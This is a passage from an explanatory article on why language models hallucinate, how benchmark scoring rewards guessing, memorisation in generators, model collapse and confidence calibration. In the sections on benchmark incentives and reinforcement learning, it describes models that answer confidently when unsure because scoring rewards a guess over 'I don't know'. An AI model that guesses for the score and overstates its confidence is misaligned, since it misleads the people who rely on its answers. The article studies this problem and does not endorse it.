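When the share that appears once is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million, so 20% is a good approximation only for very large datasets. The researchers also describe a calibrated learner whose error is hardly above the share that appears once, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

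The proof treats each fact as an independent random draw, but many real facts are partly predictable. A person's first name, for example, is some evidence of the decade they were born in. More training text helps with facts that it repeats, but it may also add new facts that appear only once.

### Patterns that a model fails to capture

Other errors occur even when the data contain a clear pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D. The task is hard partly because a model may receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of as single letters.

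Some models make errors because they can't represent a pattern in their training text. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", or with "his mind" if "She" is replaced by "He". Both versions end in "out of", so the model gives the same probabilities for the next word. If the two sentences are equally common, it errs at least half the time, however much text it has learned from. A model that can represent the pattern avoids this kind of error without needing any new facts.

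The same distinction applies to image generators, although Kalai and colleagues give no examples of image errors. A picture of four apples is an invalid response to a request for five. The rule is learnable, so this error resembles the miscounted letters. A hand with six fingers also breaks a regularity found in many training pictures, and better models should make such errors less often. The appearance of a particular village church is more like a birthday. If the church appears in one training photograph or none, the model can't infer the shape of its tower from other churches and needs a reference picture.

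Other complaints about images do not fit the analysis. Someone who asks for a harbour at dusk has not named a real one, so an invented harbour is not an error. Ugliness is a matter of degree, but the analysis needs a line between valid and invalid images. If someone asks for a bat, meaning the animal, and gets the sporting equipment, the error depends on an intention that was not in the prompt, and Kalai and colleagues exclude such cases.

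The numerical bound is also hard to apply to images. So many different pictures of five apples are valid that V/E may not be small, and if it exceeds 1 the bound is uninformative. Diffusion models train on a reweighted version of the likelihood bound, so the argument that cross-entropy keeps δ small does not carry over directly. For images, the analysis can suggest why an error occurs but not how often.

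### Why post-training may not stop the guessing

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", and developers have several methods that reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to evaluate their models undermine these methods. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores 0. A guess can never score lower than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of scoring.

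Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards also discourages a model from answering "I don't know", as Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, points out in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*. In DeepSeek-AI's method, if 4 of 16 answers to a question are right, each of the other 12 gets an advantage of about −0.6. An "I don't know" among them would get the same −0.6 as a confident wrong answer, so training would make the model less likely to say it.

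*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with a probability c of being right then has an expected score of

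c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only if the model's probability of being right, c, is greater than the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% likely gains 0.2. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and none for an error creates the same incentive. The researchers want the main benchmarks to adopt such rules because developers pay little attention to separate hallucination tests.

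The argument proves that right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing, but it does not measure how much of today's hallucination this scoring causes. To measure that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without this scoring and compare how often they hallucinate.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy because some correct first answers were discarded. A developer who is judged on accuracy therefore has a reason not to use it.

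*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested four models with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below a system that always abstains. They were still guessing too often, since the answers they gave were right less than 75% and 90% of the time, respectively.

Moon tested the proposal on 12 versions of smaller open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of post-training. When the prompt stated the rule with a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by just 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, although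 the rule requires more abstention at a higher threshold.

The models might have failed because they could not judge how likely their answers were to be correct. To test this, Moon gave them a candidate answer and the probability that it was correct, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037.

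Training only partly helped. The model OLMo 3 was trained on examples of when to answer and when to abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when asked to reply in a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, compared with 5% or fewer without that request.

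These results do not refute the argument about incentives, because developers had not optimised these models for such tests. The results do show that adding a scoring rule to the prompt is not enough for small models, and that a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is responding to the stated penalty for errors. Larger models may behave differently, as the four in the *Nature* study at least moved in the right direction.

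A program outside the model can also apply the threshold by comparing it with an estimate of the model's confidence. When Moon tested this method, the share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9. But when Moon calibrated the estimates on one collection of questions and used them on another, the score at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than the score for always abstaining.

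### Objections to the analysis

Kalai and colleagues consider hallucinations inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise states that a model can abstain from unanswerable questions, though such questions mean its accuracy will never reach 100%. Some commentators have read the proof as showing that hallucination is incurable, which is broader than the mathematical claim. Storchan (2026), in *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, describes hallucination as inherent in the statistical design of language models, and argues that OpenAI's paper recasts the chatbot as a work assistant instead of a substitute for an encyclopedia.

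The proof's assumptions are more open to criticism. It assumes error-free training text, which is unrealistic, although mistakes in real text would probably make a model err more often. It also divides outputs crudely into valid ones and errors, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one with twenty. A less obvious problem is that when the bound covers many prompts, V is the largest number of valid answers to any prompt and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. A single open-ended request, such as one for a poem, can make V/E so large that the bound no longer implies a minimum error rate for the whole set. The theorem is therefore most informative for short factual questions.

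A model with a search engine can look up a birthday instead of remembering it. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations, but argue that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search also may not help a model count the letters in a word. HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers, has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated on it in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

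On the research questions, search reduced the share of Claude's references that did not exist or were wrong from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that their source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so the model still often attributed details to sources that did not contain them. Developers have released stronger models since this test, so these rates are probably out of date.

However, Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, notes in IBM's article that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not useful. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, says in the same article that developers could penalise "I don't know" less during pretraining, but that this might have other undesirable effects.

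A generator that avoids errors may have to leave out valid outputs as well as abstain from some questions. Suppose a generator has seen 2, 4, 8 and 16 and has to produce more numbers of the same kind. The hidden rule may be "even numbers" or "powers of two". If the generator produces 6, it may be wrong. If it produces only powers of two, it never errs, but it misses most of the valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan in 2024 and by Kalavasis and colleagues in 2025 that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training examples either produces some invalid outputs or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

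Feedback can ease the trade-off. If the generator can check whether 6 is allowed, it can rule out one of the two rules. Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2018 that a learner that can check whether outputs are valid needs only a reasonable amount of data to minimise hallucinations. However, their method takes too much computation to be practical.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs a regular test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the original version had 6,000 expert-level questions on business, law, health, the humanities, science and engineering, and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

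wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore measures what a model does when it fails to give a correct answer, not how often its answers are wrong. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This score matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.

The following breakdown for three models is calculated from their published scores. The GPT-5.5 figures, from Artificial Analysis' spring results, are for the older version of the test, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

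| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, November 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in November, but it rarely abstained. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly, and it must have left roughly half or more without a full answer. In early September, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. A model can therefore get a low rate by abstaining on almost everything, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

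Models have nevertheless improved. When the test started in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, the best score was 54, though Artificial Analysis had by then removed questions that had become too easy. The improvement does not depend only on general ability. In March 2026, Grok 4.20 had a record low hallucination rate of 22%, but it scored 48 on a general index on which the leading models scored 57, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*.

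Which model scores higher also depends on the penalty for errors. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 beats Carbon 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1 point per error, Carbon leads 54 to 46. With a penalty of 3 points, the same answers would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2. However, both models might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated that penalty.

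## Do generators copy their training data?

A generator that only repeated its training data would make few false statements but be of little use. Developers want new output that resembles the data. But the usual training loss for diffusion models is lowest when the model can produce only its training images.

### What a perfect fit means

A classifier can memorise its training photographs and still label new ones correctly. For a diffusion model, a perfect fit determines the output itself. Predicting the noise in a noisy image, a·x + b·ε, is equivalent to predicting the clean image x. If x can only be one of N training images, the prediction with the smallest squared error is a weighted average of them:

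best guess = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N·x_N

The weights add up to 1. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give them as

wᵢ proportional to exp(−(squared distance between the noisy image and a·xᵢ) / (2b²))

Each weight is the probability that the noisy image came from that training image. Suppose there are two training images, one white (every pixel is +1) and one black (every pixel is −1). If the pixels of the noisy image add up to S, the odds that it came from the white image rather than the black one are exp(2aS/b²). With S = 1 and strong noise (a = 0.6, b = 0.8), the odds are about 6.5 to 1, so the best guess is a mix of 87% white and 13% black, which is a light grey.

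The next step of generation moves the image towards this grey, which raises S, and also lowers the noise level. At a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the odds would be 85 to 1 even if S were still 1. Almost all the weight soon goes to the white image, and generation ends with that image. Other starting noise leads to the black image, and these are the only two possible results. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) conclude in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality in a diffusion model's output comes from the model's failure to minimise the training loss. A theory then has to explain why networks fail in a way that produces sensible new pictures.

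### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from convolutional networks, a common design for images that applies the same small filters at every position. Such a network's output at a pixel depends only on the patch around it, and identical patches are treated alike wherever they are. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible denoiser under these two restrictions. It is again a weighted average, but each pixel has its own weights, set by comparing the patch around it with patches from anywhere in the training images.

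With one black and one white training image and patches of 3 by 3 pixels, this denoiser can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. For example, it can produce stripes two pixels wide but not a lone white pixel. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with image size, even though there are only two training images.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and trained networks the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures. They measured agreement by r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction. In their main comparisons, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96 for two network designs and four collections of small images. The formula needs no training, but they set its patch size to match the trained networks. The patches are large at the start of generation and shrink to less than about five pixels across near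 the end.

These small patches explain why networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. The formula predicted the same errors from the same noise. Near the end of generation, one part of the picture can turn into a sleeve without any information about how many sleeves are elsewhere.

The patch theory works less well for networks with attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other. For one such network, the theory's median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that can only return training images. The network often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted an incoherent mosaic. Many diffusion models use attention, so the patch theory is at best a partial explanation of how they work.

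*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) found closer agreement early in training. After 10 to 30 passes through the data, a local formula predicted the pictures generated by attention-based networks with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, and the agreement then slowly declined. At that stage, networks trained on two sets with no images in common produced nearly identical pictures from the same noise. These pictures can't be copies of an image that only one of the networks was trained on.

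They also derived a condition for copying. A local denoiser memorises when the patch it uses carries more information about the original image than the logarithm of the number of training images. For 50,000 images, the threshold is 15.6 bits, just enough to identify one of them. More noise, smaller patches and more training images all make copying less likely. The condition leaves out other effects of a network's design and training.

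### Limited capacity and early stopping

A network may also avoid copying because it is too small to store its training set. Buchanan and colleagues propose that a network memorises when storing as many images as it can hold gives a lower training loss than learning the general pattern. They calculated the size at which networks should start to memorise, and networks trained on artificial data did so close to that size. They used artificial data because the test requires knowing the true distribution, which nobody knows for photographs.

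Another explanation is that developers stop training before copying begins. Two teams found in 2025 that the number of training steps before copying starts is proportional to the number of images. If copying started after 100,000 steps with 2,000 images, it would start after 100 billion steps with 2 billion images, far more than anyone could run. Marion and Wu confirmed the proportionality using between 2,048 and 16,384 small photographs. They think the question of why large diffusion models do not generally copy their training data is "largely resolved".

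They argue, however, that the existing explanations do not yet form a theory of generalisation. Nobody knows how patches, capacity and training time interact, or what a network learns before copying begins. In their experiments, larger networks started copying sooner but also produced better pictures before that point, so the ratio of capacity to data cannot be the whole explanation. Picture quality also worsened and then recovered during training, for reasons they could not identify, although this did not happen in similar experiments on ImageNet.

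They also found that the Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of quality, was almost the same whether generated images were compared with the training images or with unseen test images, even as the network went from producing new pictures to producing copies. A good score is therefore not evidence that a generator's pictures are original.

### Which images does a model copy?

A model that produces mostly new pictures may still copy some of its training images. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that text-to-image generators memorise individual pictures even when trained on billions.

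Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that models are most likely to copy images whose pixels differ most from those of their nearest neighbours in the training set. Their networks copied images of trucks and cars more than images of aeroplanes and ships, which often share a blue background. They also copied portraits of people in hats more than other portraits, which vary less. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first among images that had many others like them.

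Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained models on 20,000 artificial strings and found that the models first copied those made of common parts. The strings were all different, so removing duplicates is not enough to prevent copying. A model trained on 10,000 celebrity portraits first copied faces with common combinations of attributes, such as hair colour and make-up.

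The two studies define rarity differently. A portrait with ordinary attributes can still differ greatly from other images in its pixel values because its background is unusual. Merger and Goldt also measured how often a model copied each image, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured how early in training the model first copied it. These differences may reconcile most of the results, but the hats are still hard to explain, because a hat is probably a rare attribute and should delay copying. Researchers would have to apply both measures of rarity to the same models to settle the matter.

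Shah and colleagues propose a way to reduce copying. They start from a 2020 result by Feldman that the best classifier may have to memorise. If a breed of dog appears once in a training set of n photographs and makes up about 1 in n future cases, memorising that photograph helps with those cases. Noise blurs such rare groups together, so they argue that diffusion models need to memorise only at low noise, where the models add fine detail. For the high-noise steps, which determine the composition, they train the network on a single noisy version of each image and never show it the clean one. They report much less copying with no loss of quality, including for models trained on just 300 faces.

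### How much can a language model store?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models on random data. Random data contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised until this capacity was full, then stored less about individual passages as they began to generalise.

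Other measurements differ from 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 in its own small models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2.0 in a small add-on network of the kind developers use to customise a model. Capacity evidently depends on the network, the data and the length of training.

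Even at the highest estimate, a model could not store a large training set word for word. A model with 8 billion parameters would hold 28.8 billion bits, which is 0.06 bits per token if it trained on 500 billion tokens. If each token takes 3 bits to store, once the model's general knowledge of language has narrowed down the possibilities, the model could store at most 2% of the text, and that would use all its capacity. But it would have room to store particular books in full, because a book of 130,000 tokens would need only 390,000 bits, less than one part in 70,000 of the capacity.

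*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured the probability that a model continues a passage from a book with exactly the next 50 tokens. Most models had memorised little of most of the well-known books tested, but the seven largest had memorised very large parts of some. A model that scored low elsewhere could still have memorised a famous passage, perhaps because other sources quote it. The seven largest models, for instance, had memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*.

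Matches of 50 tokens in a row are not coincidences. If a model gave each correct token a probability of 50%, it would produce all 50 about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. To produce them once in 100 attempts, it has to give the correct tokens a typical probability of about 91%.

### Repeated text

Duplication in the training data is one of the strongest influences on what language models memorise. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that models generated about ten times as much memorised text when developers had not removed duplicates. Doubling the number of copies of a passage more than doubles the memorisation, and models seldom memorise text that is rarely repeated.

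How much a model memorises a text also depends on the amount of other data it trains on. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen texts into the training data a known number of times. Models with 8 billion parameters memorised less of these texts when they trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Smaller models forgot texts that appeared only early in training. Larger models memorised more at the same number of repetitions, and their memorisation was measurable after fewer repetitions. A developer who makes a model bigger without adding data should therefore expect more copying.

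Removing every repetition from the training data can make a model's predictions worse. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that repeating a small collection of stories improved predictions on new stories of the same kind, but also made the model memorise the repeated ones. The paper's method is designed to keep this improvement by confining the memorised details to separate parts of the network, and it worked in models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

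### What counts as a copy?

Generators can reproduce particular training examples, sometimes at length. However, a language model cannot contain all its training text if that text far exceeds the model's capacity. Some evidence suggests that every image generated by a small convolutional network is a collage of pieces from its training images, but the final pieces are only a few pixels across, too small for anyone to recognise their source. This has not been proven for models with attention.

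The result also depends on how researchers define a copy. Merger and Goldt count an image as copied if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This test can miss a copy when the training set contains two nearly identical pictures. A close imitation of both may be at distances of 2 and 3, so it would count as new.

Tests of whole examples also miss copied parts. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measure how often parts of the output appear in the training set beyond what a fair sampler would produce:

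partial copying = (observed share − fair share) / (1 − fair share)

If 60% of the generated parts appear in the training data and fair sampling would give 20%, the score is 0.5. In the researchers' experiments, this score rose before the models copied any complete example. Models at this stage also overproduced common features, and the researchers identify this blandness with "slop". Any excess over fair sampling counts as copying, even if the model merely produces common parts more often. Calculating the score also requires knowing all the valid parts, which is rarely possible for real pictures or text.

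### Training on generated data

The web now contains much generated material, so new models learn partly from the output of old ones. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that indiscriminate training on such output causes model collapse, in which rare cases disappear from the output and it becomes narrower with each generation of models.

Chance alone can produce this effect. Suppose one dog picture in 1,000 shows a rare breed, and each new model trains on 1,000 pictures from the previous one. The probability that a sample contains no picture of the breed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Once the breed is missing, later models cannot learn it. If 100 of the 1,000 pictures are fresh photographs, the breed has a 9.5% chance of reappearing in each round.

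*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes model collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data. In image experiments summarised by *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025), rare types vanished after 5 to 10 rounds of such training. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) interprets collapse as a shift from generalising to memorising, so repeated training on generated images may also increase copying.

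These experiments leave out the real data that developers normally keep. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* reports a proof that, in linear regression, the error stays bounded if each round adds generated data to all the earlier data instead of replacing it. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) proves that mixing in fresh real data at every round can prevent collapse in linear models with more parameters than examples.

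According to *Context Collapse* (2026), however, Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Critics argue that accumulating data only delays collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulation cannot improve models from one round to the next.

Part of this dispute is about definitions. Suppose a model trained on real data has an error of 10%, and repeated training on a mixture of real and generated data raises the error to 12%, where it stays. This is not collapse as originally described, in which models get worse until they are useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly higher than the same amount of natural data would give, and the example may meet that definition. The theoretical guarantees on both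 sides also come mainly from simple models, so developers of large models can't derive a safe proportion of generated data from either the 0.1% figure or the protective effect of real data.

Generated data can also improve models if someone selects the data well. In DeepSeek-AI's reinforcement learning, for example, the program that checked the model's answers added information the model did not have. Most text and pictures on the web have no such check. *From Collapse to Improvement* notes that several teams have proposed ways to filter generated data, but that nobody has thoroughly evaluated how well these filters prevent collapse.

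## Can a system tell when it is likely to be wrong?

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning, because someone can then check it. Classifiers and language models compute a probability for each possible output, which developers can use as a measure of confidence. This helps only if the system is right more often when its confidence is higher.

### Calibration and separation

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of 100 answers that it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. To measure departures from this, evaluators sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

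ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 65% in the second, so

ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.08

The system is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. If evaluators put all 100 answers in one group, the two errors would partly cancel and the expected calibration error (ECE) would be 0.04, so the ECE depends on how the answers are grouped.

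A calibrated system may still be unable to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't show which answers to check. Another system, also right 80% of the time, might give 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but flagging every answer below 98.5% would catch all its errors. AUC, calculated by comparing the confidence of right and wrong answers, measures this separation and is 0.5 for the first system and 1 for the second.

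Real models can also have similar AUCs but very different ECEs. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five open language models on seven tasks. On the task of finding the most plausible continuation of a text, GLM-4 9B had an AUC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.016, while Qwen3 4B had an AUC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.182.

Calibration is easier to improve than separation. Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant T, which engineers choose using labelled examples held back from training. Raw scores of 2.08 for dog and 0 for both cat and horse give "dog" a probability of 0.80 when T is 1, 0.59 when T is 2 and 0.97 when T is 0.5. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy does not change. With only two labels, the ranking of cases by confidence also stays the same, so the method cannot improve separation.

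### Image classifiers have become underconfident

Researchers used to regard overconfidence as a general fault of neural networks. According to *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), a 2017 study judged the networks of the time poorly calibrated, but Minderer and colleagues argued in 2021 that newer ones were calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then reported that three vision foundation models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older network, the Vision Transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%), but it had a larger expected calibration error, which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy (0.094 compared with 0.038).

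The newer models' calibration improved under distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original photographs, while the older networks' ECE was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The improvement comes partly from two errors cancelling, since the newer models started out underconfident and shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. For example, if a model's average confidence falls from 77% to 72% and its accuracy falls from 86% to 76%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 4.

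Temperature scaling on familiar photographs removes the models' initial underconfidence, which would otherwise offset the overconfidence caused by a shift in the images. It cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But on the two most severe levels of artificial image damage, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

The pattern did not hold for photographs of skin lesions. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned networks on these photographs and then degraded the test images, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with the error rate, even for the newer designs. A hospital therefore has to measure calibration on the kind of images it uses.

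### Three measures of a language model's confidence

To estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, developers can read the probabilities of its tokens, ask the model to state its confidence, or sample several answers and count how many agree. Token probabilities are easiest to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. For open questions, the probability of one answer is split between different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Grouping sampled answers by meaning before counting them avoids this problem, but it requires running the model several times.

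In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The table gives average ECEs calculated from their published results. The post-trained models used their normal chat format.

| Measure of confidence | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
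| Probability of each option's letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an option is correct | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

For the last two rows, the researchers asked about each of the four options, including the three wrong ones. A model that always gave 100% would have an ECE of 0.75, so the post-trained models' 0.61 is very poor. The confidence these models gave for an answer was also 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the chat format presented the answer as their own than when the same answer came from the user.

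In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its answers. They sampled 50 answers per question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Pretrained models of all sizes were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics when they answered directly. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

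Pretraining encourages calibration because cross-entropy penalises misplaced confidence. Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the model's average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining makes such corrections when a model can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Models often can't predict this when they have to reason first. On school mathematics, pretrained models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the sampled answers were different.

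Reinforcement learning creates a different incentive. If a calibrated model samples the same two answers 60% and 40% of the time, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always giving the first answer raises this to 60%. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%, even though that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

Fine-tuning can reverse some of the damage. Xie and colleagues took a version of Qwen3 4B already trained with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned it on examples of correct answers. Its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.88. More reinforcement learning on the same data instead made its confidence less reliable. The training data covered all seven test tasks, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

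According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models without special training tend to state only a few different confidence values, and these distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities do. Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately, for example by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21 if it always states 70% and 0.30 if it always states 100%.

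None of the three measures is clearly best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that rank them differently and shows that the ranking can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared all three on 50 difficult science questions and found differences well within the margin of error.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

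A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" cannot correctly label a picture of an aeroplane. To flag such inputs, developers usually check whether the classifier's confidence is low or whether its internal features for the image are far from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither check measures whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training images.

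A classifier trained on cats and dogs can have low confidence about a familiar kind of picture if it is ambiguous, for instance because it shows both animals. The classifier may also confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the aeroplane happens to have a feature that separates the two. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

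A network's features can fail to show that an input is unfamiliar when the network never needed to learn the relevant difference. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs much the same features as cats, so distance from the training features distinguished dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Larger models trained on more data learn more of these differences, but the improvement with scale is slow.

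A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of the input itself, which seems closer to what the detector needs but is not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs. An input that is improbable under the familiar distribution can be even less probable under any likely alternative. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The values −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the familiar curve, but 2 is about 7 times as probable under the unfamiliar curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. The detector can't distinguish these two cases without some information about the unfamiliar inputs.

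Training a system on examples of "anything else" can teach it to recognise inputs outside its known classes, but only those similar to the examples. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network then placed bottles and cans in that class, but often failed to place hamsters or mice there. Training a system to cope with a change can also make the change harder to detect. If engineers train a tissue classifier to ignore stain colour, its output should not reveal that a hospital has changed its stain.

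### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and does not require calibrated confidence. Suppose a hospital has 99 labelled slides that played no part in training. The procedure is:

1. For each slide, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the right label.
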